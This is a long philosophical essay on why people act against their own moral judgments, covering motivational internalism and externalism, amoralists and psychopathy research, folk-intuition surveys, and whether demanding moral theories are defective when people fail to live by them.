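Suppose she acts on the judgment as soon as doing so requires little sacrifice, although she has learned nothing new about the argument. That would be one sign that her safeguard screens out demanding judgments rather than mistaken ones. It isn't conclusive, because a smaller sacrifice also reduces how sure she needs to be. But if she was already 70% sure and needed to be only 20% sure, a discount on lentils shouldn't have changed her decision.

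She may also be suspicious only of arguments that she finds inconvenient. The argument that one chicken more or less changes nothing relies on a disputed premise about how farms respond to demand. If she accepts it after a moment's thought but wants years to consider the argument against buying the meat, caution doesn't explain the delay. A cautious person would also try to become less unsure, such as by reading the best reply or giving up chicken for a month, which she can easily reverse.

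What she says about other people may be the most revealing sign of whether she really doubts the argument against factory-farmed meat. If she thinks it may contain a flaw she can't find, she should hesitate to blame a friend who serves such meat. If she blames the friend without hesitation and buys the same chicken the next day, she trusts the argument enough to hold other people to it.

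## Must a moral judgment move the person who makes it?

A shopper who blames a friend for serving factory-farmed chicken and buys the same chicken the next day may have wanted to avoid buying it, but wanted a cheap lunch more. Or she may not have wanted to avoid it at all. Motivational internalists say that if she sincerely judged the purchase wrong, she must have wanted to avoid it at least a little. Externalists say she could have sincerely judged it wrong without any desire to avoid it.

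Internalism has some intuitive appeal. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, point out that we tend to doubt the sincerity of someone who calls eating meat wrong but shows no motivation to avoid it. Kauppinen, in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, describes a deeper reason: judging acts right or wrong would seem pointless if it made no difference to what people want.

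### Three claims that conflict

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith named his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* after a conflict between three claims that are each plausible alone. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them. In simplified form, they are:

1. Moral judgments are beliefs.
2. A moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation to act on it.
3. Beliefs alone do not motivate. Motivation also takes a desire, and a person can have any belief without having a particular desire.

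Claim 3 comes from David Hume. Someone who believes that it's raining won't take an umbrella unless she also wants to stay dry, and she can believe that it's raining without minding getting wet. If the shopper's judgment about chicken is a belief of this kind, she could hold it without any desire to avoid the chicken. But if moral judgments necessarily motivate, she couldn't hold it without some such desire. At least one of the claims must therefore be false or need qualifying.

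Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. On their view, condemning the purchase is more like being against it, or telling oneself not to make it, which would explain why the judgment motivates. Externalists deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that, for externalists, a judgment motivates only if the person also has a relevant desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Other philosophers reject Hume's theory. Some of them think that beliefs can sometimes motivate by themselves, and others think that moral judgments are a third kind of state, partly like beliefs and partly like desires.

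Smith wants to keep all three claims by weakening the one about motivation. The strength of that claim determines how much the gap between judgment and conduct matters to the dispute.

### Hare and the £5 voucher

R. M. Hare's version of internalism is the strongest. Most internalists claim only that a moral judgment brings some motivation, which other desires may outweigh, but Hare holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something does it if she can. A single person who sincerely made such a judgment and could act on it, but didn't, would refute him.

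The shopper looks like such a person, but Hare could deny this in two ways. She might be psychologically unable to resist, as he thought St Paul was when he complained of doing the evil he didn't want to do. We could test this by offering her a £5 voucher for choosing the lentil salad. If she takes it, it is hard to believe that she couldn't resist the chicken. Hare's other reply is that she is using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people think. This fits her poorly, since so few people condemn eating meat.

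Hare could still insist that she must be insincere because she didn't act. But then no behaviour could count against his view, and we could learn nothing from it about how people behave. The gap is therefore good evidence against his view, although it can't strictly disprove it, because he can always give this reply.

### Following a change of mind

Smith claims that someone who judges an act right is motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational. He allows that depression, exhaustion or weakness of will can remove the motivation and leave the judgment in place.

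Smith's main argument begins with people who change their minds. Suppose a man intends to vote for a libertarian party because he thinks he ought to. A friend persuades him that his basic values are mistaken and that he ought to vote for the social democrats. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for them. Smith thinks any theory has to explain why motivation follows judgment so reliably in such people.

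In *The Moral Problem*, Smith explains the link between moral judgment and motivation by what a moral judgment is. Someone who judges an act right believes, roughly, that he would want himself to do it if he were fully rational. A voter who believes this about voting a certain way, but has no desire to vote that way, lacks a desire he thinks he would have if he were fully rational. If he is rational, he will acquire it. Smith can still accept Hume's theory, because an irrational voter could have the belief without the desire.

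Externalists have a simpler explanation, which is that the voter has always wanted to do whatever is right, so he wants to vote for the social democrats once he believes that doing so is right. Smith objects that this gives good people the wrong concerns. He argues that a good person wants her children to be happy for their sake, not just because wanting this is right, and he calls caring only about rightness itself a fetish.

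The objection is weaker than it looks, because a person can care about someone directly and also want to do right. A father may look after his son out of love and also want to do right, which helps on nights when he is too tired to feel much love. A desire to do right also naturally explains how people act just after changing their minds. Someone newly convinced that buying chicken is wrong may at first avoid it only because she thinks she should, and come to care about the birds later. Strandberg's *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* examines several accounts of moral motivation that externalists could use in reply to Smith. Copp's *Belief, reason, and motivation* (1997) argues that Smith's defence of the link between judgment and motivation fails.

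Experiments that change people's judgments might seem to test Smith's starting point. After the second California class on meat, for example, students' purchases only loosely followed their judgments. Smith can reply that he was talking about good and strong-willed people, and that wanting to avoid meat is not the same as avoiding it. But he then needs a way to identify strong-willed people without checking whether they act on their judgments, because otherwise his claim about them would be true by definition.

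In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still treats the conflict between the three claims as the central problem about the nature of morality. But he now thinks his original argument for analysing value in terms of rational desires led to "a dead end". That argument required all fully rational people to end up with the same basic desires. He instead defends a similar analysis by starting from what it is to be an agent.

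### Patrick can't be bothered

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the amoralist as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. If such a person is possible, simple internalism is false. If she can also be practically rational, Smith's version is false too.

The American philosopher David Brink argued in the 1980s that we have to take seriously the amoralist, who agrees that morality requires him to keep a promise but asks why he should care. Internalists have to say that the amoralist doesn't really agree, or that he cares a little after all. Brink thought this dismissed a real question instead of answering it.

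Internalists often reply that the amoralist uses moral words only in inverted commas, to report what other people call right or wrong. This works for someone who repeats conventional opinions, but less well for an amoralist who disagrees with nearly everyone around him. He might argue, with original reasons, that his whole society is wrong about how to treat chickens, and still not care what happens to them.

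Smith answers by comparing the amoralist to an imagined woman, blind from birth, who has a machine that lets her name colours correctly by touch. Philosophers disagree about whether she fully grasps what "red" means, so using a word correctly may not be enough to show that someone understands it. The amoralist could likewise be very good at identifying wrong acts without making real moral judgments. But people normally learn what is red by seeing it, and it's less obvious that they learn what is wrong by wanting to avoid it.

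In 1999, the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir introduced the most ordinary amoralist in the debate, a man named Patrick. He meets Virginia, who has risked her social position to help a stranger suffering political persecution. Patrick could help another such stranger with almost no sacrifice. When Virginia tells him he is morally obliged to help, he readily agrees but says he can't be bothered. He later shows no regret.

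Patrick may have agreed just to end the conversation. He may be depressed, or hiding a fear of the authorities. Or he may mean what he says and not care. Svavarsdóttir argues that we should treat the last explanation like the others, and reject it only if the evidence counts against it. Anyone who wants to rule it out in advance has to give an argument. She suggests that internalists may be concluding that such people could not exist only because they are rare.

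That seems right as a method, but the story gives us little reason to choose the last explanation. We would need to know what else Patrick does with his supposed judgment. If he criticises others who refuse to help, or argues about which refugees have the strongest claim, his agreement starts to look real. But criticising others may also mean that he cares a bit.

### Normal conditions and bounced cheques

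James Dreier, an American philosopher, proposed in 1990 that the link between judgment and motivation holds only in normal conditions. This accounts well for depression, since nobody expects a severely depressed woman to want what she usually wants. Patrick is harder to account for, because he seems normal in every other way.

Dreier's claim is trivially true if "normal" means "such that moral judgments motivate". To make it substantial, internalists need another description of normal conditions, one that excludes everything that can break the link between judgment and motivation, and nothing else. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, doubt that anyone can provide one. They raise the same problem for versions of internalism that rely on practical rationality.

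Moral judgments might be described by their function. A heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart, because its function is to pump. If the function of moral judgments is to guide action, a judgment that produces no motivation could still be a moral judgment, but a malfunctioning one. Patrick could then exist, but something in him wouldn't be working properly.

Other philosophers apply the link to whole communities, a view known as communal internalism. They hold that Patrick can make moral judgments only because he belongs to a society in which such judgments generally motivate people. Similarly, a cheque that bounces is still a cheque, but it wouldn't be one if no bank had ever paid a cheque.

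These weaker versions are more plausible, but they no longer create the puzzle. If Patrick can judge that he ought to help without wanting to, his judgment could easily be a belief of the kind Hume described. Internalists who accept only a weaker version can't simply use the link between judgment and motivation to argue that moral judgments are not beliefs.

### Looking for no motivation at all

Each view has its own counterexample.

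| View | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Hare's | Someone who sincerely judges that she ought to act, can act, and doesn't |
| Simple internalism | Someone who sincerely judges that she ought to act and has no motivation to |
| Smith's | The same person, if she is also practically rational |
| Dreier's | The same person, in normal conditions |
| Communal internalism | A whole society that makes moral judgments but never has any motivation to act on them |
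| Externalism | A proof that nobody could make a moral judgment without being motivated |

The shopper's weekly purchase of chicken counts against only Hare's view. The other views allow a moral motive to be outweighed, and her purchase shows only which motive was stronger. If the lentil salad costs £1 more than the chicken and her judgment makes her willing to pay 40p extra, she will buy the chicken every time, even though her judgment motivates her. Most experiments on moral conduct have the same limitation, because researchers test whether people resist a temptation.

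To find someone with no moral motivation, we would need a choice in which doing right requires no sacrifice. *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2014) describes one in a thought experiment. Anna is buying a phone, and the cashier shows her two identical ones at the same price. If she takes the one on the left, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. Someone who says it would be wrong not to take the left one, and then picks at random, seems to have no moral motivation.

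But a real experiment of this kind would have trouble distinguishing no motivation from very little. An indifferent customer would take the left phone half the time. If Anna's judgment raised that to 55%, 100 choices would usually be too few to show it. Detecting a rise to 51% would take about 20,000 choices. Her motivation might also be stronger than it appears from her choices if something offsets it, such as a dislike of cashiers who tell her what to do.

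Internalists can therefore always say that an apparently indifferent person is motivated deep down. The philosopher Nick Zangwill compares this to a first-year student insisting that everyone is selfish deep down, according to *Motivational Internalism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection on the subject. The comparison is fair if the internalist has no other evidence. But guilt is independent evidence of motivation, and so is making an effort to avoid information. If the shopper changes the channel whenever a farming documentary comes on, her judgment probably motivates her to some extent.

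Compartmentalisation doesn't provide a clear counterexample to internalism either. If the shopper doesn't have her judgment in mind at lunch, the fact that it doesn't move her then shows little about whether it moves her when she does. She may still want to vote for a ban on battery cages when someone asks her about farming. An internalist would find it harder to explain a shopper who thinks "this is wrong" as she picks up the chicken and feels nothing.

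### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as everyday examples of amoralists. Depression may be a poor example, since Michael Cholbi, cited by Strandberg and Björklund, argues from clinical evidence that it doesn't typically remove people's motivation to act on their moral judgments.

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that clinicians associate with manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt or empathy. Psychopaths would refute simple internalism only if they made real moral judgments and had no motivation to act on them. Many experts have doubted that they make such judgments. In 1941 the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared one patient to a colour-blind man who can repeat the right words without knowing what he is missing. Sackris's *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* lists Smith and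 Jesse Prinz, both internalists, among the philosophers who have taken a similar view.

The best-known evidence came from the psychologist Robert Blair in 1995. Children as young as three can tell a moral rule from a convention. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even then. Blair found that psychopaths often failed to make this distinction. But as *Psychopaths and blame* explains, his sample was small, and the psychopaths made an unexpected mistake: they tended to say that breaking either kind of rule was wrong, even when someone in authority allowed it.

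Blair's participants were in institutions and may have called everything seriously wrong to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues prevented this by making 109 prisoners sort a list of acts into moral and conventional wrongs. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they sorted the acts.

Later reviews have also failed to find the large deficit that Cleckley described. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas such as the trolley problem, and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. An unusual answer here means being more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, a choice many philosophers think is correct. If half of a group were high in psychopathy and half gave unusual answers,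 a correlation of 0.16 would mean that 58% of the people high in psychopathy gave unusual answers, compared with 42% of the others. The team concluded that there was evidence against "a pronounced and overarching moral deficit" (quoted in Larsen, *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment*).

Some researchers conclude that psychopaths know what is right but don't care. Marshall and colleagues attribute this view to Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, who found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a similar split between what people judge acceptable and what they say they would choose. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, people with more psychopathic traits believed in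 fairness as much as others did, but were less willing to pay to punish people who acted unfairly.

None of this shows that psychopaths lack moral motivation. Participants in the fairness study may have cared about fairness, but less than they cared about the money. Many of the others only answered questions, and a prisoner's crimes show only that other motives were stronger when he committed them. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, denies that people with the diagnosis reliably lack empathy. If he is right, psychopaths are poor examples of amoralists, because they may well have some motivation to do what they judge right.

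People high in psychopathy may also disagree with others about what is right. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ partly in how they understand society's standards and partly in their own. Someone who does an act he personally sees nothing wrong with is not a problem for internalists, because an amoralist would have to judge the act wrong himself.

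Sinnott-Armstrong's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* defends something closer to Cleckley's view. He and his colleagues tested prisoners' automatic reactions to words like "murder". These reactions took less than a second and were hard to fake. The words triggered negative responses in prisoners low in psychopathy, but this effect was weak or absent in those high in psychopathy, who reacted normally to other unpleasant things. He concludes that psychopaths state moral rules only in inverted commas, as reports of what other people consider wrong.

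The experiment doesn't show that these prisoners make no moral judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong modelled it on research into implicit bias, which finds that people who sincerely believe in equality can still have biased automatic reactions. If a person can believe in equality without the matching automatic reaction, a prisoner could presumably believe that murder is wrong without the matching reaction too. We could deny this only by counting the reaction as part of the judgment, which is close to what externalists dispute.

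The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are real counterexamples to internalism, because they answer moral questions normally but often behave badly and lack the usual bodily reactions to disturbing pictures. But their normal answers are about imaginary people, and don't show that the patients judge their own choices normally.

Even a psychopath who made sincere moral judgments but had no motivation to act on them would refute only simple internalism, since Smith could call him practically irrational and Dreier could call him abnormal. Patrick, if he exists, would be a better counterexample because he has no diagnosed disorder.

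### What non-philosophers say about Anna

Philosophers often appeal to what we would naturally say about the amoralist, but they disagree about what that is. Björnsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 45 of 102 specialists favoured internalism and 37 favoured externalism. Several researchers have therefore asked people who aren't philosophers.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols told 26 students about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Of them, 85% said that John really understood that it was wrong. When Björnsson and colleagues put the same question to 93 people online, only 48% agreed. The question was also a poor test of whether a moral judgment must motivate, because "understanding" that something is wrong might mean knowing that other people condemn it, and John could have a little motivation that he ignores.

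Strandberg and Björklund asked 176 people, mostly students, about Anna, a woman who watches a programme about famine and isn't motivated "to any extent" to give money. They asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give. Björnsson and colleagues used the story about the two phones and asked whether Anna believes it is wrong not to choose the phone that helps the children. The table shows the percentage who said yes.

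| What people read about Anna | Strandberg and Björklund: could she think it? | Björnsson and colleagues: does she believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| No motivation, with no explanation | 76% | 36% |
| No motivation, but mentally healthy | 79% | not asked |
| No motivation because she is apathetic | 60% | 70% |
| No motivation because she is depressed | 79% | not asked |
| No motivation because she is a psychopath | 42% | 46% |
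| Some motivation, but she gives in to another desire | not asked | 80% |

Strandberg and Björklund think their results give little support to internalism, including versions limited to normal conditions, because people were as willing to say that Anna made the moral judgment when she was healthy as when she was depressed. In a follow-up, 81% accepted the idea of a whole society whose members were never motivated to do what they thought was required. Björnsson and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion and think most people are internalists about moral belief.

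The results differ most when Anna has no motivation and nobody explains why, possibly because of the wording. People can agree that something *could* be the case because they can't rule it out, and still think it isn't. If that explains the difference, many people think that Anna could make the judgment without any motivation but probably doesn't, which is almost exactly Svavarsdóttir's position. The stories also differ in that giving to famine relief costs money and choosing the left phone doesn't. It may be harder to believe that someone would ignore a duty she could fulfil for free.

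People were more willing to say that Anna believes what she says when something familiar, such as apathy, explained her indifference. Björnsson and colleagues suggest that people expect moral judgments to motivate unless something gets in the way, much as Dreier would say. But an externalist would expect the same pattern. If a lack of motivation is only evidence that Anna doesn't believe what she says, it should count for less when something else explains it. The researchers tried to prevent this inference by saying that Anna classifies acts as other people do. However, they put "morally wrong" in quotation marks in the story, which may have suggested that she was only using the words. Only 36 people answered the question about belief when there was no explanation, so the true figure could be between about 22% and 52%.

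Björnsson and colleagues also argue that people who say the psychopathic Anna has a moral belief may not mean a real one. When the story said that Anna calls acts wrong only because other people do, 45% still said she believed the act was wrong, almost the same as the 46% for the psychopath. They also asked other participants whether Anna *herself* thinks it is wrong, which seems a better test of sincere judgment. Only 20% said this of the Anna who copies other people, compared with 49% for the psychopath. So many people apparently thought the psychopath had made up her own mind about the phones and didn't care.

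Surveys like these matter most if internalism is a claim about what people ordinarily mean by moral words. Smith made such a claim in 1994, when he wrote as "a representative member of the folk". He now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more varied than he imagined, and says his main interest is in concepts available to anyone who understands the basic structure of the world. Surveys can't refute that version of his view, but the fact that most of us would doubt Patrick's sincerity can't support it either.

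## Is a moral theory defective if people do not live by it?

We usually blame a person who agrees that she ought to help a stranger and then doesn't, but when almost nobody does what a moral theory requires, we often blame the theory. We might mean that people don't follow the theory, that they can't, or that they can't tell what it requires, which are different complaints.

People's failure to follow a moral theory isn't evidence that it's false. If every surgeon in a country stopped washing their hands, hand-washing would matter just as much. Estlund (2011) points out in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that it wouldn't surprise us if people never became very good, but to think this we already need a standard that they fail to meet. If people rejected the theory after careful thought, their disagreement might be evidence against it, but the shopper accepts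 the judgment she acts against.

People's failures can still affect what they should do next. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagine Professor Procrastinate, who has a duty to review a book for a journal but will never write the review if he accepts the job. They conclude that he ought to turn it down, and also that he ought to accept it and write the review. Estlund argues that these conclusions are consistent because a duty to do two things together needn't include a duty to do one of them alone, just as steak sauce is good with steak but not much use without it. So even if Procrastinate's laziness is a reason for him to refuse the job, he still has a duty to accept it and write the review.

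### Bill and the people behind him

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The Dish's *Wired To Be Immoral?* (2014) quotes the philosopher Jason Brennan, who worries that this principle might excuse people from a lot, because many people may be not just unwilling to make large sacrifices but "unable to be willing". If so, a theory that required those sacrifices would be false.

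Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that "ought" implies "can", but denies that it implies "can bring oneself to". His example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill can't bring himself to take it to the dump because he is so selfish, not because he has a phobia or compulsion. Estlund's definition is that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. Bill would succeed, so he can do it, and his selfishness doesn't cancel his duty.

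If selfishness doesn't excuse Bill from a duty, it doesn't excuse anyone else, even if every human being is selfish. Estlund adds that if a trait could cancel duties by being part of human nature, then natural cruelty would make cruelty permissible.

The queue argument is convincing, but the definition of ability is less convincing. Someone terrified of heights would also succeed in crossing a glass bridge if she tried and didn't give up. Estlund sets phobias and addictions aside, and allows that some might cancel a duty. If they do, his definition doesn't distinguish them from Bill's case. The difference seems to be that Bill's incapacity is itself a moral fault. Nicholas Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails, but that it suggests another way to resist the appeal to human nature.

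Even when a duty remains, a person may have an excuse for not fulfilling it. If someone can't bring herself to cross the glass bridge to save a life, Estlund thinks her fear may reduce the blame she deserves, provided she really cares about the person in danger. Her fear wouldn't excuse her if she could cross to save a cat, or if she could cross for people of her own race but not for others. By this test, the shopper has little excuse if a £5 voucher would get her to choose the lentils.

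A theory can also be too demanding even if people could bring themselves to do everything it asks. Joseph Carens once proposed a society in which taxes make everyone's income equal, but everyone must still earn as much as possible before tax. Parents could read bedtime stories to their children only if doing so made the parents more productive at work. Carens later accepted that this asked too much. Estlund explains that it does so because activities like these are worth protecting, not because people couldn't give them up.

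### Three drugs and no diagnosis

A stronger objection to a moral theory is that people can't tell what it requires. In *Making Morality Work*, the American philosopher Holly Smith examines how error, ignorance and uncertainty prevent people from using moral theories. Suppose a theory requires a doctor to do whatever is best for her patient. If she gives him a drug that she is sure will cure him, but it harms him, she has used the theory but was mistaken about what it required. If she has no idea which drug will cure him, she can't use the theory at all.

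Smith treats error differently from ignorance and uncertainty. According to a review of her book *Making Morality Work* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts her "Austere Response" to error, on which a theory is no worse because people misapply it. On this view, the doctor who made an honest mistake did the wrong thing, but we can excuse her. For ignorance and uncertainty, Smith thinks a theory needs a second tier of simpler, ranked rules, called decision guides. In simple cases, the *subjectively right* act is the one recommended by the highest-ranked guide that the person can use.

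The ranking matters because different guides can recommend different acts. Suppose drug A will partly relieve a patient's illness. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. Two of the guides Smith mentions are "Do what is most likely to be objectively right" and "Do what will maximize expected value". The first rules out drug A, because the doctor knows that it isn't the best treatment, and leaves her to choose at random between B and C. If partial relief is worth 60, a cure 100 and death −1,000, the expected value of B or C is (100 − 1,000)/2 = −450, so the second guide recommends A. Most of us would want the doctor to follow the second guide, even though she would know that giving A isn't the objectively right act.

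Smith starts from a strict requirement, which she calls the Usability Demand, that every person must be able to use an acceptable moral theory on every occasion when she has to decide. In *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, Clarke-Doane (2021) replies that no theory meets it in the sense most relevant to action, because even someone who knew all the moral facts would still have to settle what to do. The shopper illustrates this, since "don't buy factory-farmed chicken" is about as usable as moral rules get. She already knows what her theory requires, so a more usable one would help the doctor but not her.

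### A standard and a method

Utilitarians often answer the complaint that their theory is unusable by separating a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Bales gave an influential version of this reply in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971). Act-utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. Critics objected that people could not apply it in practice. A bystander who stopped to compare the consequences of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him would let him drown. She would also have to decide whether comparing consequences was worth the time, then whether *that* question was worth the time, and so on.

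Bales replies that these are objections to a way of making decisions, not to an account of what makes acts right. The right act could be the one with the best consequences even if working out the consequences is a bad way to find it. Similarly, the best lottery ticket to buy is the one that will win, but nobody can use this to choose a ticket.

Richard Brandt raises a harder objection, and Bales gives the same answer to part of it. A Frenchman in wartime England hears the government ask everyone to save fuel by keeping their rooms at 50°F. He reasons that most English people will obey, so heating his own room to 70°F won't affect the war and will make him more comfortable. If everyone reasoned like this, the war would be lost. Bales thinks this counts against the Frenchman's way of deciding. The case doesn't show that it would be right for everyone to turn up the heating, because the war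 effort would then suffer. But Bales concedes that the theory has a serious flaw if it makes it right for a few people to stay warm while everyone else is cold.

Consequentialists, who hold that consequences determine what is right, often recommend simpler methods of choosing. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why they should choose mainly by rules. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, goes further, arguing that a person can have good consequentialist grounds for having a character that sometimes leads him to do wrong.

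Railton's example is Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and sees her every other week. One week she seems low, so he makes an extra trip. He knows that he would have done more good by giving the fare to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village. The trip is wrong by Railton's criterion. But to be the sort of man who would have stayed at home and donated the money, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might also be more cynical and self-centred.

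Suppose that each year Juan's extra trips do 50 units less good than the wells would have done, but that a less devoted Juan would do 80 units less good elsewhere in his life. He should then stay devoted, even though each extra trip is wrong. If the wells would have done 100 units more good than the trips, he should try to become less devoted. Railton claims only that devotion may do more good overall, which is hard to deny but also hard to check.

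### The friend who came out of duty

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, objects to theories that split people's reasons from their motives. (By schizophrenia he means this split, not the illness.) In his example, you are in hospital, bored and restless, and a friend crosses town again to cheer you up. When you thank him, he says that he is only doing his duty. At first you think he's being modest, but he means it literally. He came because he thought it was the right thing to do, or because he didn't know anyone who needed cheering up more, and not because he likes you.

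Stocker thinks the visit lacks something valuable. If the friend is motivated by a theory of duty or the general good, he isn't acting for your sake, so he isn't much of a friend. If he comes because he likes you, he is a better friend, but his motive no longer matches the theory's reason for coming. Stocker thinks a good life needs motives and reasons to match. He allows that a mismatch is sometimes better for everyone else, and says the world would have been better off if Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, hadn't been motivated to do what he thought he should.

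Railton's example of Juan partly answers this worry. Juan says he does things for Linda because he loves her, and he defends close relationships in general only when a friend asks about all the needier people in the world. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his play until he learns to love the game itself. The player then plays better, and he doesn't have to hide from himself that he still wants to win.

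Stocker had already doubted that this works for love. He thinks that someone who believes love needs an outside justification can keep loving only through something like self-deception. The tennis player example is a good reply to that. But Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that the conditions on which Juan stays in the relationship are a more basic problem than his motives. He would try to live differently if he thought his marriage couldn't be morally defended.

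Railton points out that most commitments are conditional, and that someone committed to both a spouse and a child can't put both first when the commitments conflict. This helps less than he suggests, because people usually accept that a marriage may end over something between the couple, such as cruelty or betrayal, whereas Juan's could in principle end because he could do more good elsewhere. Linda might reasonably mind that. Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, call a theory alienating if accepting it inhibits a person from properly taking part in an ideal such as friendship. By that definition, a theory could be alienating even if the person never thinks about it when he's with his friends.

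### Is Juan compartmentalising?

Like the shopper, Juan has a moral standard that he doesn't consult when he chooses. But when his friend raises the question, he isn't surprised and has an answer ready. He would also change how he lives if he found he couldn't defend it. The shopper has never checked whether her lunches are defensible by her own standard, and she would probably find that they aren't.

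Juan isn't compartmentalising when he makes the extra trip, because he knows that the money would do more good elsewhere. If he also judges that he ought, all things considered, to stay at home, his trip shows weakness of will. Railton can then approve of a character that includes some weakness of will, while still counting each lapse as wrong.

Consequentialism could even recommend full compartmentalisation in strange enough circumstances. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people follow Immanuel Kant's moral theory. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton doesn't think this would make consequentialism false, because whether a theory is true and whether people should accept it are separate questions.

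The shopper might use Juan's defence and say that she does more good by not thinking about chickens at lunch, but she could avoid thinking about them just as well by deciding once, at home, to order the lentils from now on. That habit would be a decision procedure in Railton's sense, because she would have chosen it to serve her standard. Her present habit only keeps her from applying that standard.

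### Another £100

The pond argument in the donation experiments comes from Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Singer argues that we ought to wade in to save a drowning child, even though our clothes will get muddy, because we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He argues that the same principle requires people in rich countries to give to famine relief, however far away the famine is.

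Suppose a woman takes home £30,000 a year, and each £100 she gives prevents a serious illness in one child. £100 is trivial compared with a child's illness, so she gives it. The next £100 is just as trivial, and so is the one after that. Each gift is slightly harder than the last because she has less left, but even the 200th takes only about 1% of her remaining money. By then she has given away two thirds of her income and can no longer afford holidays, her evening class or the fares to visit her sister. Singer's principle may well still require the 201st gift.

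Her sacrifices add up, but so do the benefits, since her 200 gifts have prevented 200 illnesses. If we compare her total sacrifice with the total benefit, Singer's argument looks as strong as it did at the start. To resist it, we have to compare her *total* sacrifice with the good that the *next* gift would do.

The Australian philosopher Garrett Cullity calls this an aggregative approach in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), and contrasts it with an iterative one that considers each gift afresh. On the first approach, the woman asks whether she has already given so much that another £100 would be too much to require. But her earlier gifts do nothing for the next child. If she passed a child drowning in a pond on her way home from making her 150th gift, most people would think she still had to wade in, though they might be less sure if a child fell in every hour.

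Cullity also gives a reason for having a limit. We help people partly so that they can have friendships and projects of their own. If it were wrong to have these while others were in need, it would be odd to have a duty to give them up so that other people could have them. This is a better kind of reply than saying that people can't bring themselves to give more, because it depends on what is worth having in a life. It works less well for a child who will die without help, since we hardly need to think about her future friendships to see why we should save her. It also justifies keeping friendships much better than it justifies buying new sofas, so many well-off people would still owe more than they give.

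Another reply is to accept the demand. Singer thinks that our ordinary standards are too low, and Brennan notes that Singer himself gives less than he says he should. This gap between Singer's judgment and his conduct is no more an argument against his theory than Bill's rubbish is an argument for dumping. In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Singer suggests a much easier public standard of about 5% of income for people who are financially comfortable and more for the very rich.

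This is another case of separating a criterion from a decision procedure. The woman does much less good by giving £20,000 in one year, burning out and never giving again than by giving £3,000 a year for 30 years, a total of £90,000. Railton adds that how much morality demands depends on the state of the world and on what others do. Where a good public system of disaster relief exists, people needn't interrupt their lives after every flood, so supporting such a system may do more good than helping on one's own. However, someone who meets an easy standard may stop asking whether she could do more.

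Whether the woman's conduct falls short of her moral judgment depends on what she thinks she ought to do. If she thinks she ought to make each of the 200 gifts and makes 30, she has broken her own standard 170 times, but if she thinks she ought to give a tenth of her income, the same 30 gifts meet it exactly. Judging acts one at a time usually has the opposite effect with chicken, because one sandwich seems too small to matter and the shopper may never consider the 2,000 she will eat in her life.

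### Taking sides

Singer, Railton and Smith all assume that people need moral judgments to decide what to do. In *Mysteries of morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) argue that evolutionary theories have focused on conscience, which regulates a person's own conduct, and neglected condemnation, which leads people to judge and punish others. Someone deciding whether to steal faces a different problem from someone watching a theft, so different mental mechanisms probably deal with each. DeScioli and Kurzban suggest that conscience may partly be a defence against other people's punishment.

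*The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, a later review article, describes moral judgment as an evolved strategy for choosing sides in conflicts. Suppose two villagers quarrel while ten others watch. If the ten support their own friends, they may split five against five and turn the quarrel into a feud. If they all support the more powerful villager, he can do what he likes to everyone. But if they all support whoever hasn't broken a rule, they can end up on the same side without giving anyone that power. This would help explain why people's moral judgments focus so much on actions and less on intended consequences, since witnesses can agree on whether one man took the other's goat more easily than on which man would have made better use of it.

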